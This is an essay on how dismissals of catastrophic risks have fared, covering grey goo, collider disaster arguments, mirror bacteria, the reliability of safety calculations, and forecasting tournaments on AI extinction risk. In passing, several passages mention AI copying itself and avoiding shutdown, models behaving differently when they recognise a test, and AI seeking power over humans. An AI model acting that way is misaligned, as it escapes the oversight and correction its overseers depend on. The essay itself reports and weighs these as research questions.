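In his 1986 book, Drexler promised the molecular assemblers that have never arrived, but he also warned that such machines might get loose. Suppose a tiny machine and each of its copies can copy themselves every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, their number would have doubled 36 times, to about 69 billion. Drexler calculated that they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, unless they ran out of raw materials long before. Machines that could feed on plants and animals might reduce all life to dust, or "grey goo".

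Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a much wider audience in a 2000 Wired article. The same year, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas tried to work out how fast the goo could spread. Turning living things into machines takes energy, which ends up as heat. He estimated that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need some 20 months to consume all life, and that faster ones would produce enough extra heat to be detected. These estimates don't rule out the disaster, but they turn a two-day scenario into one that people might notice and fight.

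Smalley, the chemist who had objected to assemblers, continued the argument with Drexler in Chemical & Engineering News in December 2003. Drexler answered that his machines would work like a factory, with conveyors and positioning devices. Smalley replied that anything resembling the machinery of living cells would have to work in water, which would greatly limit what it could build. He ended by telling Drexler, "you and people around you have scared our children," which, unlike his point about water, is not a reason to doubt the machines.

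Drexler himself did more to weaken the warning about "grey goo". In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that nobody would need a machine that could survive in the wild, because a fixed factory could build things more efficiently. They added that a factory that depended on special chemicals and an outside power supply couldn't escape and survive there. Drexler said that year that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

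Drexler still thought that the machines were possible and that somebody might build a dangerous replicator deliberately, so he hadn't conceded Smalley's point. But he no longer thought it was likely to happen by accident, and he now worried more about new weapons. People who cite grey goo as a scare that science refuted are therefore only partly right. Most people stopped worrying because nobody was close to building the machines, which is still true.

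### The Moon is still there

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal history of the fears about colliders, traces the alarm to a magazine's letters page, where a reader asked whether the machine might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicist Frank Wilczek answered that this was not credible, but he raised another possible disaster, in which hypothetical lumps of matter called "strangelets" might convert any ordinary matter they touched into more of the same. He called this disaster "not plausible", but journalists were soon asking about it.

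The laboratory asked Wilczek and three other physicists to investigate. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues calculated in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that gravity in the collisions would be at most 10⁻²² times as strong as the nuclear force, much too weak to form a black hole. They also corrected a misunderstanding about energy. Hitting a fastball involves far more energy than one of these collisions, but that energy is spread through the whole ball instead of packed into a nucleus.

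Their other main argument came from cosmic rays, particles that cross space at nearly the speed of light and have been running into each other for billions of years. Some physicists had speculated that a violent enough collision might tip empty space into a different state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. About 10⁴⁷ natural collisions comparable to RHIC's have happened close enough for the effects to have reached us, and RHIC would add only about 2 × 10¹¹. So the chance that RHIC would do what none of the others had done was at most about

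2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

To assess the risk from strangelets, the four physicists looked at the Moon, which has no air to shield it. Iron nuclei from space hit iron nuclei in its surface about 60 billion times a second, or roughly 10²⁸ times since it formed, and these collisions have not destroyed it.

This is a very good argument, but it has a gap. A strangelet created by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would keep moving fast and may break up before it could do harm, while two beams that collide head-on could leave one almost at rest. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into newly forming stars and make them explode. Since few stars explode, they calculated that the risk was at most about 2 in a billion for each year that RHIC ran. But this limit fails if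 a strangelet would last long enough to destroy the Earth but not long enough to reach a star.

Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, points out that Jaffe and his co-authors first said the Moon's survival gave very large safety factors. In a revised version, they admitted that strangelets with unlucky properties would invalidate every such limit, and relied on theory instead. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* quotes Dar and his colleagues calling their own limit "safe and stringent". That limit allows a 2 in 100 million chance of catastrophe over ten years, which comes to 120 expected deaths among the six billion people then alive.

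Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another gap in 2005. If collisions often destroyed planets, only people on the lucky surviving planets could study the question, and they would conclude from their survival that collisions were safe. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by using evidence about when planets form, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. RHIC had already been running for five years. Cegłowski makes a similar mistake when he tells his audience that their presence proves the Los Alamos physicists right. Their presence proves that the air didn't catch fire, but not that the risk had been low.

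The argument ruling out black holes also had to be revised. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's assumptions. If space has extra dimensions, gravity might be much stronger at very short distances. By 2001, some physicists hoped to study black holes at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine near Geneva. They expected the holes to evaporate at once, but nobody had ever seen a black hole evaporate.

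Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered this in 2008. They noted that several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the ones that cosmic rays make would have got stuck inside the Earth long ago. If they lost their charge too, they could pass through the Earth, but very dense stars would stop them. Any black hole that could consume the Earth quickly would also consume those stars quickly, and astronomers can see that many of them are very old.

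Most physicists never thought the colliders were dangerous, and both ran for years without a disaster. But the 2008 safety argument was much better than the one in Wilczek's 1999 letter, largely because people kept objecting.

### Backwards bacteria

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things use almost entirely left-handed building blocks for proteins and right-handed sugars for DNA. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would have all of these reversed. According to Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, scientists first warned against trying to make one in 1992, but others long thought it a worthwhile goal.

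Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* recounts that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation granted $3 million to a project to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". The biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay were among those who hoped to help create them. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* describes one attraction for drug companies, which grow bacteria in vats and sometimes lose a whole vat to viruses. Those viruses probably couldn't infect mirror bacteria, because they wouldn't recognise the molecules.

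Outside the vat, the same property would be frightening because predators might not recognise the bacteria as food, and immune systems, which identify invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, might fail to stop them. Ornes describes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* how Kevin Esvelt of MIT started reading about the danger after the foundation Open Philanthropy began funding his work in 2019. By 2024 many of the researchers who had met in 2019 to promote mirror biology had changed their minds.

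Adamala recalled that experts in biosafety, immunology and ecology had regarded mirror cells as science fiction. She had assumed that the immune system would somehow detect any invader, and was surprised to learn how much it depends on handedness. So the people who knew such a cell might be feasible didn't know how dangerous it would be, and the experts who could have told them saw no reason to think about it.

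Adamala, Agashe and colleagues published their warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, in *Science* in December 2024, along with a 299-page technical report. The 38 signatories recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows they would be safe. Laplace would have found these witnesses unusually credible, since several were asking people to stop something they themselves had wanted to do.

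The warnings about mirror bacteria could still be wrong. The biochemist Andrew Ellington doubts that mirror bacteria would compete well with natural ones. Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* reports a study suggesting that mirror bacteria would struggle to find food in the wild, because most sugars and amino acids there have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, including glycerol, which natural bacteria can live on. The only conclusive test would be to make the organism and release it.

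Governments and international bodies have already responded to the warnings about mirror life. *Mirror Life*, published by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board in March 2026, described the risks as "extraordinarily high" and called for clear red lines, although it estimated that the first mirror organism was at least a decade away. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium. In July the United States Government (2026) added the creation of mirror organisms to the research that federal money may not support. The policy doesn't ban privately funded work or most work done purely on computers, and there is no binding global ban, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out.

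The response to mirror bacteria has been quick for an organism that doesn't exist, partly because little would be lost by not building one. A mirror bacterium would have hardly any practical use that mirror molecules don't already offer. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one mirror-image building block, and almost nobody wants to ban those. The remaining disagreement is about how early in the research to stop, because progress on useful mirror molecules also makes it easier to build the whole cell.

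### When the safety argument is wrong

People who call a disaster absurd often point to an expert calculation that puts its probability close to zero. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such a number can mislead. An expert who calculates a risk of one in a billion has shown only that this is the risk *if the argument is sound*. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

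P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first part is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second part is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report has a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand. The case where the report is sound adds about one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

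Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Some flawed papers are never retracted, so 1 in 1,000 is not a pessimistic guess at the chance that a paper is flawed. The calculation about strangelets and exploding stars had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far more than the risk that the physicists were trying to measure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the LHC would make a dangerous black hole, but nobody's reasoning is reliable enough on its own to justify that much confidence.

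Experts have made large mistakes when a great deal was at stake. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers at Los Alamos expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15. They had counted on only the lighter of the bomb's two kinds of lithium to produce fuel for the fusion reaction, but the heavier kind, lithium-7, produced it too. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

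Bravo was two to four times as powerful as predicted, and the smallest safety factor in the 1946 report on the atmosphere was 1.6. An error as large as Bravo's could have eliminated that margin if a bomb had ever heated enough air to a high enough temperature. But Bravo's designers left out a reaction, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed more fusion than they thought would really happen. The bombs were also far too small to heat that much air, which gave them a second reason to think the atmosphere would not ignite.

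Ord and colleagues classify Bravo as a failure of the *model*, meaning the description of the particular case. The *theory* behind a model can also fail, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it from inside. The *calculation* can fail too, as when NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Rechecking the arithmetic would have caught NASA's error but not Kelvin's.

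The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the safety argument is flawed. Compared with the example, the table changes only this number.

| Risk if the safety argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues calculated that if we would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster if it is flawed must be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume the chance was that low without an argument for it.

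Jaffe and his co-authors said that the assumptions that defeat the evidence from cosmic rays would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. Someone who finds a flaw in an argument for safety has not thereby found evidence of danger, and has to go back to their prior probability, which is what they would have believed without the argument. So the formula still depends on a judgement of how implausible the disaster is. My proof that dropping a pencil won't end the world may contain a mistake, but I have no reason to think that dropping it is riskier than holding on to it. The case is different when someone has described a mechanism for the disaster, as Teller did.

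The best protection against a flawed argument is a second argument that doesn't depend on it. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano because each layer of their argument works even if the one before it fails. Repeating the same calculation with the same theory protects only against mistakes in the calculation.

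The formula limits arguments for danger in the same way. Suppose someone has an argument that makes disaster 99% certain. If there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 5% in that case, the total is

0.99 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.708

or about 71%. To be more than 90% sure of disaster, this person must either be more than 90% sure that the argument is sound or have some other reason to expect disaster without it. Drexler's doublings were a correct calculation, but they were never a good reason to be sure of grey goo, because the model behind them assumed that somebody would build machines that could live in the wild.

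Less extreme estimates change much less. If an argument puts the chance of disaster at 10%, and we assume the same 30% chance that the argument is flawed and a 1% chance of disaster if it is, the overall chance of disaster is still about 7%.

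## How judgements of implausibility about AI have fared

Someone has to supply the probabilities in formulas like these, and people's estimates for AI differ by more than a hundredfold. Nobody can check an estimate of the probability of extinction in time for the answer to be useful. But people on both sides have also predicted what AI would be able to do by a certain year, and many of those predictions can now be checked.

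### A tournament about extinction

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. Some were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about events less than two years away. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. Participants estimated the chance of various disasters, answered dozens of questions about nearer events, and tried to persuade each other, with money for those who did it well.

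The table gives their median estimates for the period up to 2100, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). A catastrophe is the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. In the rows about AI, the experts are AI specialists.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
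|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the AI experts in their study thought extinction by AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. After four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's view.

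The experts weren't a random sample of people who know their subjects. About 42% had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long worried about extinction. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. People who rated the risk from AI as high also tended to rate the risks from nuclear war and engineered diseases as high, so some of the gap between the two groups' estimates probably comes from general views about how dangerous the world is rather than from knowledge of AI.

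The very low estimates are also suspect. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the answer format affected the tournament less, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts already had an opinion. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could substantially change the 0.38% estimate.

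### The answers that came due

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament had answers. These results are better evidence than a collection of famous mistakes, because the institute chose the questions in 2022, before anyone knew which forecasts would be wrong. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

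| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters had expected the olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030. Under the logarithmic score, the superforecasters' total penalty for the four results was 10.4 and the experts' was 6.2. Someone who gave each result a 50% chance would have had a penalty of 2.8. So on these questions, Yudkowsky was right that people would have done better to say "I don't know".

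If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a likelihood ratio of about 65. But all four probably happened because AI improved faster than nearly everybody expected, so together they should count for not much more than one result. The olympiad result alone gives a ratio of a little under 4.

The same people overestimated progress in green technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and green technology. This made them more accurate about AI and less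 accurate about hydrogen, and the two groups did about equally well across all 38 questions.

The institute also tested two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Individual forecasters beat neither, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. This is evidence for the absurdity heuristic, or at least for the similar assumption that next year will be like this one. A person who followed it would have done well on most of the tournament and badly on the olympiad. The group's median forecast was much better than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule, and there is only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

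The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimate of any long-term risk, including extinction. A weak connection could still exist, because accuracy was measured on thirty-eight questions about subjects as different as bioweapons and hydrogen, and luck could have affected the scores a lot. For now, the results don't show that either the worried or the sceptical side deserves more trust about 2100.

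### Eight weeks with the other side

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander suggested that the groups had failed to converge because many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and a couple of months of exchanging comments, alongside a dozen other questions, wasn't enough. Some participants complained that anonymous users were slow to reply.

Rosenberg and colleagues tried to do better in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of the worried group. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays on the most important century and questioned outside specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call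 with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views.

The sceptics' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to governments or the public taking AI more seriously, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

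Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. At the end, each side listed the other side's best arguments, and the lists matched well. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that understanding a view may take more than being able to summarise it. Still, the participants had followed the arguments for weeks and remained unconvinced.

The sceptics and their opponents both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. For the sceptics, it was that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. For their opponents, it was that humans would survive alongside something smarter, since many large mammals died out after humans arrived on their continents. The sceptics also argued that extinction would require a long chain of things to go wrong, whereas their opponents thought survival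 was the outcome that depended on a long chain of events.

Sceptics and their opponents also trusted different kinds of evidence. Sceptics put little weight on theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted demonstrations. Their opponents thought base rates were little help with something so new. Neither approach is silly, but sceptics will be slow to recognise a danger that gives few early signs, and their opponents can talk themselves into dangers that don't exist.

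The groups looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and should change somebody's mind. The question most likely to reduce their disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and said that such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The median worried participant gave it a 25% chance. But for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average reduce their disagreement only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

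This is less stubborn than it sounds, because a person who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect to be talked out of that estimate. If she thought there was a 20% chance of seeing evidence that would raise her estimate to 1%, her estimate should already be at least 0.2%. Confident people expect most future evidence to leave them confident, whether their reasons are good or bad.

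For each group, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. If five prominent alignment researchers were asked again and three had halved their estimates, the median worried participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Participants were probably treating a change of mind as a sign of new evidence, which is reasonable. But if the members of a group all wait for each other to change their minds, the group could take a long time to change its view.

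The sceptics still took the risk seriously. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy, while the worried group gave 40%. The two groups disagreed mostly about timing. The worried group's median estimate for the year when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

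In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different panel about a milder outcome than extinction. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's estimates of the chance that an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. So superforecasters don't consider every kind of AI disaster implausible, and they were more pessimistic than the experts on this question. But an event that kills 50 people is far short of extinction, so the survey doesn't show whether superforecasters now put the chance of extinction above the 2022 figure of 0.38%.

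### Cegłowski's cats and Ng's Mars

People who write essays against superintelligence seldom attach probabilities to their objections, which makes the objections harder to grade. Still, in his 2016 talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski gave eleven technical objections besides the outside-view argument about the visitors in robes, and some of these included claims about how AI would develop.

Judgements that claims about AI are implausible have done badly. Cegłowski observed that AI was succeeding because people poured huge amounts of data into fairly simple neural networks. This was true, and it remained important to companies' progress. But he took it as a reason to doubt runaway self-improvement, arguing that nobody could improve such a network except by retraining it on even more data. He added that he couldn't make himself a great neurosurgeon by operating on the part of his brain that does neurosurgery,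 because brains are too interconnected.

Without operating on itself, an AI can write the code and run the experiments for the next model, which the company then trains. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This estimate also counts against Thorstad's expectation that bottlenecks would hold such progress back. The improvement is still far slower than the growth in Bostrom's model, so although Cegłowski was wrong about why the process couldn't start, he may yet be right that there will be no explosion.

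His argument from childhood fared worse. Intelligent animals take years to grow up, so he thought we might have to change an AI's "(figurative) diapers for decades". Language models instead learn in a few months from text that people have already written, and a company can then run as many copies as its computers can handle.

He also objected that nobody could define intelligence, so we didn't know whether it was a quantity that could keep growing. Philosophers still can't agree on a definition, but engineers turned out not to need one to improve a model's results on one test after another. The best AI score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* In November 2026 people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians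 had been trying to prove since 1859.

The objections about what a clever machine would want, or manage to do, are still unresolved. Cegłowski pointed out that Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. Experiments on persuasion suggest that people are easier to influence than cats, but making someone slightly more willing to believe a conspiracy theory is far from controlling them. Cegłowski also thought that complex minds would have complex motives, so a machine that loved paper clips would write poems about them instead of turning us into them. Nobody knows yet whether he was right about that. He was right that brilliant people on a desert island couldn't make a microchip, and an AI that wanted to do without humans would have to run a very large industrial economy.

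Two of his objections support the other side. He argued that intelligence isn't everything, since emus defeated Australian soldiers armed with machine guns in the 1930s. But settlers had already exterminated the emus of Tasmania, King Island and Kangaroo Island, mostly with little effort. He also said that people who can't build a secure webcam won't manage to build a machine whose values stay fixed while it rewrites itself. This is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence would be safe, but it doesn't make it less likely that somebody will build it.

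In a widely quoted remark from 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought both might be serious problems one day, perhaps in hundreds of years, but there was nothing productive to do about them yet.

Ng did not believe the danger was near and declined to work on it, though he didn't say it was impossible. His joke about Mars makes the disbelief and the refusal look like one decision. Eleven years later there is still nobody on Mars, while AI has solved problems that no living mathematician had managed to solve. No AI has turned evil and taken over, so strictly speaking his forecast stands. But the claim that nobody could usefully work on the problem is harder to defend now. Researchers have capable models to experiment on and study,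 among other things, why those models behave differently when they recognise a test. They couldn't have done that in 2015, but fewer people would have been ready to start if everyone had waited as Ng did.

### Bold predictions that failed

Anyone who had believed every bold prediction about AI would have a poor record too. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, yet by 1985 they could do very little of it.

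That same year the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the whole field in a paper called "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". Cegłowski made the same comparison half a century later. Dreyfus lost a game of chess to a computer in 1967, but he had still been a better guide than Simon to the next twenty years. In 1967, someone who correctly said that a computer would not become chess champion within ten years would have sounded much like someone who wrongly said that it never would.

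Hinton's best-known mistake came in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was completely obvious that AI would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still need radiologists. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. That year, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

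Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and somebody has to be legally responsible for the diagnosis. Hinton knew much more about neural networks than about hospitals. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration kept arguing that it takes much longer to change how people work than to build the machine. Elon Musk's 2019 promise of a million robotaxis on the road by the following year failed for the simpler reason that the cars couldn't yet drive themselves.

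These failures are as hand-picked as the stories about aeroplanes and rockets, so they can't be used to estimate how often bold predictions fail. But they show that being alarmed about AI, or having helped invent it, doesn't make someone good at predicting when things will happen. Anyone who discredits the superforecasters for their olympiad forecast also has to count Hinton's prediction about radiologists against him, including when judging his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction.

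### From capability to catastrophe

Many people called the warnings fantastic because they thought powerful AI was itself fantastic. Newport still says superintelligence is many key innovations away, and Mittelstadt and Wachter wrote in 2023 that we weren't on the path to it. The results in mathematics and AI research are evidence against such views, because they are much more likely if we are on that path than if we aren't. Anyone who dismissed the danger only because they thought machines would never be that capable should now be considerably less sure.

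But the warning needs other premises. Carlsmith's six steps multiplied to about 5%, and only the first two concern whether people can build powerful AI and will want to. Somebody who used to accept his figures and is now certain of both steps should replace 65% and 80% with 100%:

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099

The total rises to about 10%, which is a large increase. A score on a mathematics test can raise the total further only if it is also evidence about the other four steps, such as whether it is hard to stop an AI from seeking power. Fast progress might affect those steps indirectly, since it leaves less time to find and correct mistakes.

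In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics and the worried group agreed that powerful AI was likely but disagreed about how dangerous it would be. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks, and the worried group gave 88%. If only AI of that kind could cause the catastrophe, their forecasts imply that the risk once it exists is roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and roughly 23% for the worried group. They would therefore disagree almost as much if both were certain that powerful AI was coming.

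One of their questions can probably now be answered. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the open problems on David Hilbert's list from 1900, or one of the open Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. The sceptics, who were less afraid of AI, thought this more likely than the worried participants did, with a median forecast of 20% compared with 10%.

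Both groups had also forecast how the result would change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The sceptics would put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't. The worried group would put it at 20% if AI succeeded and 23.75% if it didn't, so they thought a success would, if anything, be slightly reassuring. These were ten-minute forecasts, and people are not very good at predicting how they will react. When the worried group spent an hour reconsidering a different question, whether AI would cause two escalating disasters by 2030, their estimate of catastrophe if this happened fell from 37% to 17%. Still, neither group's view of the danger had depended much on whether AI could do great mathematics. They had expected METR's findings to change their views far more, and that question stays open until the end of 2030.
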